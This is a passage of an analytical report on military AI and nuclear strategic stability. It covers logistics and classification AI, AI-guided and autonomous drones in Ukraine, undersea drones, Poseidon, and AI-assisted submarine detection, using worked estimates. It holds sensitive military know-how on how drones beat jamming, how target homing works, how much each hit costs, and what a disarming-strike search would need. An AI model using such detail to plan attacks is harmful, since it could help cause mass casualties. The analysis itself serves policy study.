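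The command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, supplied these figures, which describe activity more than results. Some of the prototypes are still in use, which is better evidence that they helped. Data on whether fewer shipments arrived late would be better still, and the command's tool already counts late movements. General Randall Reed, who leads the command, said in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) that such systems had helped speed up options and decisions, but he gave no figures for the improvement.

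Staff can check the software's count of late flights against the movement records, but an omission is harder to notice. If the software skips a cable saying that a country has closed its airspace, staff may find out only when that country turns a flight away.

### Drafting and sorting documents

Language models need little preparation for office work, because the existing documents serve as the data. The models save hours of reading and writing first drafts. Their success is measured by the time saved, minus the time people spend checking the results, and by the number of errors those people miss.

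The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026), but a much smaller group, about half a million "power users", seems to rely on it heavily (Harper, 2026). There is less evidence of what this use achieves. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time could take five (DefenseScoop, 2026), but he was giving an illustration, not a measured average. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000 (Fortune, 2026). If each came due every year and saved 195 hours, the total would be 273,000 hours, or the work of about 150 full-time people, which is useful but tiny for an organisation of the Pentagon's size.

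A pilot announced in October 2026 will use AI for a more sensitive task, helping to decide how highly to classify information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo ordering that an Air Force system for this task start on a small scale within six months. Hundreds of officials now make the original classification decisions, using outdated programs and with high error rates. If the pilot succeeds, the system is to become the single authoritative reference for all those decisions.

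The department also has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. One person reading a page a minute would need about 1,300 working years to finish, so the case for automation is strong. But software that labelled 99.9 per cent of the pages correctly would still mislabel 140,000 of them.

Clearing a secret page for release is a worse mistake than marking a harmless page secret, because an official can correct the wrong marking later but nobody can take back a released page. Josh Wallin of CNAS thinks most information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much, but warns that AI could make mistakes faster and that an adversary could piece together a secret from individually harmless documents. A sensible pilot would therefore count wrongly cleared pages separately and have people check anything about nuclear forces.

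### Why these uses are near-term

| Use | Stage in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting part failures | Operational use on some aircraft, prototypes elsewhere | Navy and Marine Corps use on helicopters and fighters; the Army expects its first full programmes in fiscal 2027 |
| Planning transport and stocks | Operational use | Transportation Command's wartime tools |
| Drafting and summarising documents | Routine use at scale | Millions of weekly users |
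| Deciding how secret a document is | Prototype | Air Force system, pilot due to start by April 2027 |

Military uses of AI that resemble civilian work are feasible, but armed forces may still be slow to adopt them. Airlines and railways already use predictive maintenance, and one airline told GAO that more than 95 per cent of its maintenance prompts were valid. The American services have been slower because they need sensors on old vehicles, a way to move the data, and spare parts, whereas a language model needs only a computer and the documents already on it.

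These uses usually score low on the six tests for strategic effect. Producing a report to Congress faster, for example, does not change how vulnerable a rival's missiles are. As with image recognition, the exceptions depend on what the AI is applied to. Better maintenance could keep more of South's ballistic missile submarines at sea, which would help stability. Stability would suffer if a document showing where South hides its mobile launchers were wrongly cleared for release.

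### Could better supply decide a long war?

Logistics may deserve a higher ranking, because a country that can keep its aircraft flying and its guns supplied may defeat one that can't, even if neither has an advantage on the first day. Faster targeting makes supply more important, because artillery that fires faster runs out of ammunition sooner. In the war on Iran, the U.S. Navy lost access to fuel facilities in the Middle East and had to rethink how it supplied ships at sea, according to *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* (Taylor, 2026).

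In the sortie example, North flies 93 sorties a day and South flies 66 with the same number of aircraft, so North is ahead by 27 after one day, 189 after a week and almost 10,000 after a year. Better supply like this can decide a war, but North gets the advantage whoever starts it. The advantage therefore does little to make striking first more attractive, which in Schelling's model would mean raising *h*, the value of a successful surprise attack.

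AI is unlikely to produce so large an advantage. Its effect is limited when the main problem is a shortage of parts, fuel or ammunition. The plan to restore the F-35 fleet will cost $13.7 billion more than the Pentagon had planned, and software can't replace most of that spending. A rival can also buy or copy the forecasting programs, though well-organised data would be harder to copy. A Pentagon review called for common data standards 20 years ago, yet American units still keep much of the information on ammunition, trucks and crews to themselves. An armed force that solved this problem might stay ahead for years, because its rival would have to change the habits of thousands of units.

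A logistics advantage can still create some pressure. If South expects to lose a long war, it has a reason to try for a short one, perhaps by attacking North's ports and tanker aircraft at the start. It might also threaten to use its nuclear weapons, though a slow decline gives its leaders more time to try other remedies than a sudden collapse would.

Logistics AI as a whole could therefore matter strategically by shifting the balance of power over years, though any single application almost certainly does not. The evidence for this is limited to peacetime and a war in which Iran could disrupt American supply but not cut it off. A war in the Pacific could disrupt ports and networks much more. Maurer (2026), in *Military Readiness*, told the Senate in March that the services and the US command for the region had not ensured that maintenance and repair were among the objectives of their exercises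 and wargames. Exercises that tested maintenance and repair with the networks under attack would show how much of the advantage from AI survives.

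## Drones and other autonomous platforms

A drone is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submarine with nobody on board. Most military drones still have a remote pilot, but in Ukraine AI now routinely helps them navigate and hit targets that the pilot has chosen. Drones that choose their own targets have probably been used in combat there too, though the scale is not public. Few of these uses could weaken a major power's ability to retaliate. The clearest exceptions are attacks on nuclear-capable bombers. Drones that carry nuclear weapons need a separate grade.

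### Four functions

People call a drone autonomous if it can do any one of four things, and the four are at very different stages.

| Function | What the machine does | What a person still does | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellite signals | Works out where it is from cameras and motion sensors | Sets the route and the target | Routine use at scale |
| Homing on a chosen target | Steers the last stretch, even if the radio link fails | Picks the target | Routine use at scale |
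| Choosing targets alone | Searches an area and attacks what it recognises | Picks the area and the type of target | Operational use, extent unknown |
| Coordinating many vehicles | Divides the work among the group | Sets the goal | Prototype, with some claims of combat use |

A drone is an autonomous weapon in the strict sense only if it chooses targets on its own. This distinction is easy to miss in the Ukraine war because it involves so many drones of every kind. Ukraine built nearly 2 million in 2024. In April 2025 President Putin said Russia had produced 1.5 million in a year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. By then drones were causing up to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides, The Week's *Death from above* reports. The great majority of these drones had no AI guidance.

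### Navigating without satellites

Jammers on the ground can drown out the faint signals from positioning satellites. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, describes how Ukrainian long-range attack drones navigate despite jamming. A flight plan often has more than 1,000 waypoints, which take the drone around air defences and across a belt of jamming 60 km wide. An onboard computer compares the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data, and corrects the course when they don't match.

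Cruise missiles have matched terrain in a similar way since the Cold War, and what is new is mostly that cheap aircraft can now do it. The method needs recognisable ground. The American company Skydio could at first use a related technique only below 30 metres, because the view from higher up had too few distinct features, but later extended it to 300 metres. The best evidence that such navigation works under attack is a 2024 trial of the V-BAT, an American drone. On one flight, it flew through interference from seven jammers at a test range. On a second, it flew 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets then hit.

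A drone that can navigate by itself may still depend on an operator. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries, could fly parts of its route alone in early 2025, but an operator mostly flew the final approach by hand.

### Homing on a target a pilot has chosen

A pilot flies a small drone towards the enemy, picks out a truck on the video feed and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck in the picture, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline so that the tracker stays on it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for about $50 to $100. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of units use the company's drone, and its software takes over for the last 500 metres. The portable jammers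 that protect Russian vehicles reach only about 200 to 300 metres, so the drone has locked on before it comes within their range.

The figures most people quote for the benefit come from CSIS, whose interviewees said that homing raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold gain, although the midpoints of those ranges imply a fivefold one. The baseline is also in dispute. An unnamed official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* put the rate for manual drones at 30–50 per cent in 2024. This makes a large difference to the cost of a hit, which is

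cost per hit = (price of drone + price of module) ÷ hit rate.

If a drone costs $500 and a homing module adds $75 (both invented prices), each hit costs about $770 at a 75 per cent success rate. With manual drones, a hit costs about $3,300 if 15 per cent succeed and $1,250 if 40 per cent do. Homing saves money in both cases, cutting the cost per hit by 77 per cent in the first and 39 per cent in the second. Nobody has published a measured comparison, and pilots may well reserve the homing mode for targets that suit it.

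Adoption has been very fast. Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of its total drone purchases. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar that Ukraine wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, published a report titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), published thirteen months later, dates large-scale use of AI to 2025 for short-range drones and to the spring of 2026 for "middle-strike" drones, which hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

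The main middle-strike drone is the American-designed Hornet. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* puts the price at $6,000 each, so three months' supply cost about $60 million, less than one F-35. Each Hornet carries a payload of only 4.5 kg, enough to wreck a lorry but not a bunker.

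The technology still has limits. A pilot told Euromaidan Press that the system his unit had tried was "raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly with vehicles on rough ground. In October 2026 NPR's reporter watched a Fourth Law drone follow a moving car along a dirt road, though the company had arranged the test and nobody was trying to hide the car.

### Choosing targets alone

Some weapons have selected their own targets since at least the 1990s, when Israel developed the Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar that switches on. Radars are easy to detect because they emit radio signals. A drone has to recognise trucks and soldiers from camera images because they give off no comparable signal.

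The strongest evidence that a drone has chosen its own target in combat concerns a Russian model called the V2U. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian specialists examined captured V2Us and found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no equipment for an operator to control them. A missing radio doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, since it could have been flying to fixed coordinates. But Bondar also relies on the drone's observed behaviour, including independent target selection, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and kept using it despite civilian casualties.

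The evidence for other claims is weaker. Bondar infers from reported upgrades to Russia's Lancet attack drone that AI plays a decisive part once an attack has begun, but Ukrainian specialists who studied a video of one Lancet strike told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. The Hornet's system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, according to Janes, but public accounts don't make clear how often a person picks the target first. The Fourth Law says humans always select the target for its drones. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market*, published in March 2026 by the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, found that military AI in Ukraine was still mainly "human-in-the-loop".

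Militaries may give machines this choice soonest in defence against other drones. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November on Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. With more autonomy, interceptors could launch by themselves when radar detects an attack. Mistakes would be rarer, because few other things in that airspace look like a Shahed, and less likely to kill anyone.

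On the ground, the risk that a drone attacks civilian vehicles by mistake depends heavily on what share of the vehicles it sees are civilian. Suppose it attacks 90 per cent of the military vehicles it sees and 10 per cent of the civilian ones. Near the front, where 950 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it would attack 855 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so 0.6 per cent of its attacks would be mistakes. On a supply road 100 km back, where 200 of every 1,000 are military, it would attack 180 military vehicles and 80 civilian ones, so 31 per cent would be mistakes. An army that found the software reliable at the front could badly overestimate its reliability on supply roads.

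### Coordinating many vehicles

In a true swarm, the vehicles share sensor data, divide the targets and replace lost members without a pilot for each, so sending a hundred drones at once doesn't by itself make them a swarm. When Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, people steered every vehicle remotely.

In March 2025, CSIS found only small-scale swarming experiments in Ukraine. By November, KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) was listing "swarm intelligence" among the abilities of drones in the field, but it gave no test data showing how much they coordinate. V2Us appear to recognise one another by painted markings, which lets them act as a group without radio. This may be useful, but it is a long way from what the Russian company Kronshtadt presented in 2021, an uncrewed combat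 jet called the Grom that would direct up to ten smaller drones. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone has deployed such a swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers had seen none. Russia readily tries half-finished weapons in combat, so the lack of sightings is fairly good evidence that it did not have one.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Grom was still in development in 2024, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Kronshtadt's large Orion drone is in service, but Ukrainian forces have shot it down repeatedly, and wreckage showed no advanced onboard computer.

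The United States is further ahead with jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters and carry missiles for them. Two competing prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Uncrewed combat jets are therefore probably near-term, at least in small numbers. They cost millions of dollars each and need maintenance and missiles, so they will not spread the way $500 drones do. They would affect strategic stability mainly by changing the balance of conventional air power, unless an air force sent them to hunt mobile nuclear launchers.

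### Large undersea vehicles

Drones need autonomy more under water than in the air, because radio hardly penetrates the sea. On a long voyage, an underwater vehicle has to avoid collisions, correct its course and handle breakdowns without instructions from an operator.

China is building the largest undersea drones. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes two designs about 40 metres long that China was testing in the South China Sea in autumn 2025. At least one appeared in a military parade that September. The United States has no comparable project under way.

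| | China's largest designs | Orca (United States) | Ghost Shark (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 m | 26 m | 12 m |
| Range | 18,500 km | 12,000 km | 1,600 km |
| Speed | 37 km/h (claimed) | 15 km/h | 13 km/h |

The Chinese figures probably don't describe a single voyage, since moving fast under water uses far more energy than moving slowly. The designs have reached sea trials, so they are at the prototype stage. Horowitz stresses how little information is public, but thinks China could easily end up ahead in fielding such vehicles because it doesn't face the constraints that hold back the American defence industry and is more willing to deploy imperfect systems.

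These vehicles could carry torpedoes and mines or cut seabed cables. Horowitz says they are attractive because they are cheaper than submarines, risk no crew, and let a government deny responsibility. Deniability may be the most dangerous of these features. If South finds mines outside its submarine base and nobody admits to laying them, it can't tell whether North is preparing for a blockade or trying to trap South's ballistic missile submarines in port. The mines would threaten South's ability to retaliate even if no vehicle ever found a submarine at sea, which is harder than mining a base. In the Taiwan Strait, the vehicles would be more likely to affect the conventional balance, because American attack submarines are one of the strongest threats to a Chinese invasion fleet.

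### Why autonomy might destabilise

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made one of the fullest cases against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). One of their central worries is that nobody knows how two opposing autonomous forces will interact, because each government can test its machines against each other but not against the enemy's real software. If one machine mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires, the other may fire back within seconds, before anyone on either side understands what started it.

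In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz attributes the danger to such weapons' greater speed and reduced human control, and to uncertainty about what they can do, which may lead a rival to assume the worst. In 2026, he adds that a nuclear-armed government that expects to lose a fast conventional war may decide to launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, before it has lost anything. But he also notes that governments already plan for conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, and that they have strong reasons to keep control of escalation and reject weapons that take it away.

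Low cost is another concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists "affordable precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons, among the trends transforming war. The components are easy to get, even under sanctions. Investigators recovered 705 AI-related parts from Russian drones, and more than half came from American companies. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Altmann and Sauer feared that swarms would eventually give attackers new ways to strike nuclear forces by surprise.

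So far, large numbers of cheap drones have mainly affected the conventional war in Ukraine. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy said Ukraine had already contracted for five times more middle-strike capability than in the previous year, and Channel 4 News' *How drones and AI are turning the tide in Ukraine war* judged that the war was just beginning to turn against Russia. A Russian defeat caused by drones would seriously test whether a nuclear-armed government accepts defeat. But the pressure has built over months, which has given Russia time to adapt its supply routes and copy the technology.

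Drones also make it politically easier to use force. A leader who would not risk a pilot over a rival's territory may send a drone, so there will be more flights and more chances for something to go wrong.

### Are lost drones easier to tolerate?

The same absence of a crew may make each incident less dangerous, because nobody dies and no prisoner appears on television. A simple product shows how the two effects compete:

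expected escalations = encounters × chance of a clash × chance that a clash escalates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that crewed ships and aircraft have 1,000 close encounters a year, one in 10,000 ends in shooting, and a fifth of the shootings escalate. That gives one shooting every ten years and one escalation every 50. Now suppose drones bring 5,000 encounters a year, and their software makes shooting twice as likely in each. There would be one shooting a year, so drones would lead to fewer escalations only if less than 2 per cent of those shootings escalated, a tenth of the rate for crewed vehicles. In this example, tolerance for lost drones makes drones safer only if it cuts the chance that a shooting escalates by more than a factor of ten, because there are ten times as many shootings.

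In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg studied whether states respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. He put national security professionals through the same crisis in separate games, where the main difference was which type of aircraft an opponent shot down. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint. He checked the result with a survey experiment and historical cases. He attributes the restraint partly to calculation and partly to emotion, since a leader who has lost no crew has less to avenge and less public anger to satisfy.

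This is consistent with a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump at first approved strikes in response, but then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 Iranian deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

By contrast, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players acted out a future conflict in East Asia in which the forces had advanced AI and autonomous systems, and they could choose how much autonomy to give their machines. They signaled resolve by switching systems to greater autonomy, and the speed of those systems then led to the escalation. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because an attacker who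 kills no one has less reason to fear retaliation. Lin-Greenberg's finding of restraint has the same explanation.

These results are compatible because human tolerance for losing a drone helps only when a human decides how to respond. Lin-Greenberg's players had time to make that decision after losing a remotely controlled aircraft, but in RAND's game some of the responses came from machines.

Wargames are good at revealing options that planners had missed, such as threatening an opponent by increasing a machine's autonomy. A comparison like Lin-Greenberg's, which changes one detail and keeps the rest of the scenario the same, can also show that the detail affects what people choose. RAND's game had no matching version without autonomous systems, so it can show how autonomy might have caused the escalation but not that it did. Neither study gives the probability of escalation in a real crisis.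 The players faced no voters and no real deaths, and American players acting as Chinese leaders may reveal more about American ideas of China than about how Chinese leaders would act.

Governments could try to reduce the chance of a clash directly. Horowitz proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which governments would share information about where such systems operate without having to reveal their software. It would at least give officers someone to contact if one of their drones sank a vessel.

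### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its agents had hidden in lorries and driven close to the runways. The targets included long-range bombers, which Russia uses to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine but which can also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials later told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed roughly 10 of them.

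Accounts differ on the role of AI in the operation. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* says only that AI tools "probably" assisted it. Dignitas Ukraine's *Are we anywhere near Skynet-like drones swarming the frontlines?*, a blog post by a fund that supports drone projects, describes drones that had learned the shapes of the bombers, locked on to individual aircraft and steered themselves to weak points when the signal dropped. The post also puts the number of drones in the hundreds, which is too high, so its other details may be unreliable too. Zelenskyy said that each drone had its own operator.

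If the AI was a backup for a lost signal, its contribution depended on how many drones lost their signal. Suppose 100 drones attack, pilots hit with half of those they can control, and homing software hits with 75 per cent of the rest. If 10 drones lose their link, the software adds 7 or 8 hits to the pilots' 45. If 40 lose it, the software adds 30 hits to the pilots' 30. Losing 10 seems more plausible than losing 40 at bases deep inside Russia, where defenders expected no such attack. Smuggling the drones across the country and finding the bombers parked in the open probably mattered much more than AI did.

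The use was plainly operational, and it affected a nuclear force. But it did not come close to disarming Russia, which has most of its long-range nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. The method is more troubling, because mobile launchers also spend much of their time in known garrisons. If North hid drones near all of South's garrisons in peacetime, a small explosive might be enough to disable each missile, and the attack would give almost no warning. South's cheapest remedies would be shelters, nets and guards, which would help stability.

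Better autonomy would make this attack easier to scale, because North would no longer need a pilot and a working link for every drone. But North would still have to get hundreds of drones into position without one lorry driver being caught.

### Nuclear-armed drones: Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered undersea drone built to carry a nuclear warhead. It is reportedly 24 metres long, has a range of 10,000 nautical miles and launches from a submarine. Putin described it publicly in 2018 and announced a test in October 2025. Horowitz notes that analysts still disagree about whether it exists as a weapon and how close it is to service. "Prototype" is the safest grade. Near-term deployment is possible but unproven.

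The usual fear is that Poseidon would wait off an enemy coast for months or years with nobody on board to stop a mistake. Its weak point is communication, because orders to attack or turn back have to reach it under water. If the designers make it wait for an order to attack, it may never receive one, which makes it a less reliable deterrent. If they let it attack without an order, it could treat a broken link as a sign that its government had been destroyed, and start a nuclear war by accident.

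Horowitz also sets out the case that such weapons could help stability. A country with a small nuclear force might feel safer with drones that can stay at sea for months, since an attacker could not be sure of destroying them. The argument is weaker for Russia, which already has many missiles that would survive a first strike and get past American defences.

Poseidon is also far too slow to help Russia destroy American missiles before they launch. Even at 100 knots, much faster than any submarine in service, it would need 50 hours to cover 5,000 nautical miles. Its strategic grade is unusual because it could change stability through an accident or a lost link, not by threatening anyone's retaliation. Machine learning contributes little to Poseidon, because much older software can steer a vehicle along a planned route to a coastal city.

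Other governments have so far been wary. In 2016, while the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for an aircraft that would carry nuclear weapons. Russian sources have speculated about an uncrewed nuclear bomber, but only for after 2040.

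## Finding submarines and mobile missiles

No public evidence shows that any country can use AI to find enough hidden submarines and mobile launchers at once to disarm a major nuclear power. AI is improving submarine detection only gradually, and much of the new technology helps submarines stay hidden. Mobile launchers are easier to find, particularly in a small country that has few of them. AI could also create a less familiar danger by speeding up weapons research so much that satellites, interceptors and accurate missiles all become cheap at the same time.

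Deterrence relies on hidden forces because an attacker can't aim at a submarine whose position it doesn't know, whereas it can target a silo or an airfield years in advance. In the earlier example, North couldn't disarm South with a strike as long as South kept 200 of its 400 missiles hidden.

### What a disarming strike has to do

An attacker would have to destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, keep the victim from launching on warning, and shoot down any missiles that were still launched. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds a sixth requirement, overcoming the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The attacker has to find each hidden target, track it, get a weapon there before it moves away, and destroy it.

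If the attacker destroys each target with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, it destroys all n of them with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each target | All 10 destroyed | All 100 destroyed | Average survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Even 0.99 is extremely demanding. With four steps for each target, every step has to work about 99.75 per cent of the time.

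One fault can make an attack miss many targets, so real outcomes are not independent. Suppose an attacker expects to destroy 99 of 100 targets on average. If the misses are independent, it destroys everything 37 per cent of the time and almost never leaves more than five targets. If all the misses come from one shared fault, such as a crash of the network that sends target positions to the missiles, it destroys everything 99 times in 100 and nothing the other time. The average is the same, but the attacker now faces a 1 per cent chance of full retaliation. Assuming independence can therefore make a perfect strike look less likely than it is and hide the risk of total failure. The attacker can't measure that risk beforehand because it can't rehearse against the real forces. AI makes shared faults more likely in one respect, because a decoy that fools one copy of a recognition program will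 fool every copy.

A surprise attack would be easiest in peacetime. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so the attacker would only have to find a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from close to the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. But a government has the least reason to risk such an attack when there is no crisis. In a crisis, when it might be tempted, the other side would probably have already sent its launchers and more of its submarines out to hide.

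### Listening for submarines

Radar and light are of little use for finding a deep submarine, because electromagnetic waves penetrate water for 100 metres at most. Sound can travel tens or thousands of kilometres, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of submarine detection in warming seas. Navies therefore rely mainly on sonar, which can be passive, only listening for sound, or active, sending out a pulse and listening for the echo. An active pulse gives away the ship that sent it, usually to listeners much farther away than the ship can detect anything.

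A passive sonar is a line of underwater microphones that a ship tows or a navy lays on the seabed. A submarine's machinery and propeller make faint, fairly regular sounds. Software combines the signals from the microphones so that sound from one direction adds up and the rest partly cancels. It then looks for tones that stand out from the background and reports a contact when one passes a threshold. A contact gives a direction but at best a rough distance, so a submarine following another has to manoeuvre and take several bearings.

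That threshold is hard to set. A search involves thousands or millions of such decisions an hour, nearly all of them about empty water (Stefanick, *Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025). Because submarines are so rarely present, a sensitive setting overwhelms the crew with false alarms, but a strict one misses quiet submarines. Tracking software can also combine several false contacts into the path of a submarine that doesn't exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, it fails however much computing power it has.

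The range at which sonar can detect a submarine varies widely with the submarine's speed and the type of sonar. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of how far away American sonar could hear a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between Japanese islands. If the submarine moved slowly, as a missile submarine on patrol can, a towed sonar could hear it at 1 to 6 km and a large seabed array at 5 to 63 km. If it moved fast, the towed sonar could hear it at 3 to 49 km and the seabed array at 50 to 90 km.

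AI can help classify sounds, pick weak tones out of the noise and decide which contacts belong to the same vessel. Stefanick reports that the best results come from combining neural networks with knowledge of ocean physics, but the networks still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. No algorithm can recover information that never reached the microphones. Training data are also scarce, since few navies have many recordings of a rival's newest submarine moving slowly in every season.

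The most immediate use of AI is probably to save people time. American and Australian P-8A patrol aircraft drop sonar buoys that collect large amounts of data, and Breaking Defense (2024) described a plan by the United States, Britain and Australia to put AI on the aircraft to process it. This use falls under "funded programme, possibly operational". It could speed up a search considerably, but it would not increase the range at which any one buoy can detect a submarine.

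Missile submarines have been vulnerable before, without AI. During the Cold War, American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, followed Soviet missile submarines on patrol. They could do this because they were quiet and the Soviet submarines were noisy. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that the Navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China, because newer submarines are much quieter.

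### The "transparent oceans" debate

Some analysts expect new sensors and AI to make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines can no longer hide. In the most thorough recent test of this idea, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), MIT researcher Eli Sanchez finds that of the technologies in the debate, only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, and only incrementally. He thinks a threat to ballistic missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

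Sanchez examines each technology for detecting ballistic missile submarines separately, using order-of-magnitude calculations. In a summary of the work, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he rejects quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors because they don't address what limits detection now. He rejects space-based sensors and lidar, which searches with laser pulses, because they would need advances far beyond what looks plausible. He keeps AI because it addresses a real limit, the difficulty of separating a faint signal from noise.

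Stefanick's figures help explain why the other technologies perform so poorly. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and existing sensors can detect this distortion at about 1 km. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so the 6 km range claimed for quantum sensors would require 216 times the sensitivity. Magnetic decoys could also easily fool such a sensor.

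A lidar satellite would pass over about 7 km of sea every second. To hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three pulses, its laser would have to fire about 2,000 times a second. At one joule per pulse, that is 2 kilowatts of laser light. The laser would still be blocked by clouds, which cover between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Radar satellites can see through cloud and can sometimes detect the disturbance a submarine makes at the surface, but this signal is very faint when the submarine is slow and deep or the wind is strong.

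The AI part of Sanchez's finding is the most likely to go out of date, because it is based on algorithms in the unclassified literature and navies have good reason to keep their best ones secret. His case against lidar and quantum sensors depends more on physics, so it should hold up better as software improves.

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, Australian National University, 2020) is the main opposing forecast. It assesses broad areas of science instead of particular devices because it looks ahead to the 2050s. It uses Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts use to turn uncertain and conflicting evidence into probabilities. It concludes that the oceans are at least likely to become transparent in most circumstances, and that better methods of hiding would only lower the probability from "very likely" to "likely". An article from City St George's, a London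 university, suggests that this could happen as early as the 2030s, with AI predicting where submarines will be.

Bradbury and colleagues rightly say that nobody can rule out a discovery 30 years ahead by examining today's sensors. But their method can't show which discovery would expose submarines, and their probabilities are only as good as the judgements that went into them. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. The Australian forecast has little bearing on a decision about the next three years, but it matters a good deal to a government ordering submarines that will still be in service in the 2060s.

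Climate change may offset some of the gain from AI in detecting submarines. *Climate Change and Military Power* compares simulated underwater sound transmission in 1970–1999 and 2070–2099. In the later period, submarines are significantly harder to detect by sound in the middle latitudes of the North Atlantic and moderately harder in the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea, with no significant change in the South China Sea.

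### How long would a search take?

Stefanick works through a search that is deliberately generous to the hunter. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area he assumes for either Russia's or China's. Ten American attack submarines look for them at 10 km/h. Each hunter detects everything within 10 km, has no false alarms, meets no resistance and knows which fifth of the area each target is in. The chance of finding one moving submarine is

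1 − e^(−area swept ÷ area to search).

Two hunters together sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, or 576,000 in 60 days, in an area of 600,000 square kilometres. This gives them a 62 per cent chance of finding one particular submarine and about a 9 per cent chance of finding all five. After 180 days, their chance of finding all five is still only about 75 per cent (Stefanick's rounding gives 77).

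The same formula shows what better sonar processing would be worth.

| Detection range | Chance of finding one submarine in 60 days | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 62% | 9% |
| 12 km | 68% | 15% |
| 20 km | 85% | 45% |
| 30 km | 94% | 75% |

An AI system that increased detection range by 20 per cent would be valuable to a navy, but an attacker using it would still miss at least one of the five submarines about 85 per cent of the time. Tripling the range would improve the attacker's chances much more. Even then, the attacker would have to follow the first submarine it found for weeks, without being noticed, until it found the last.

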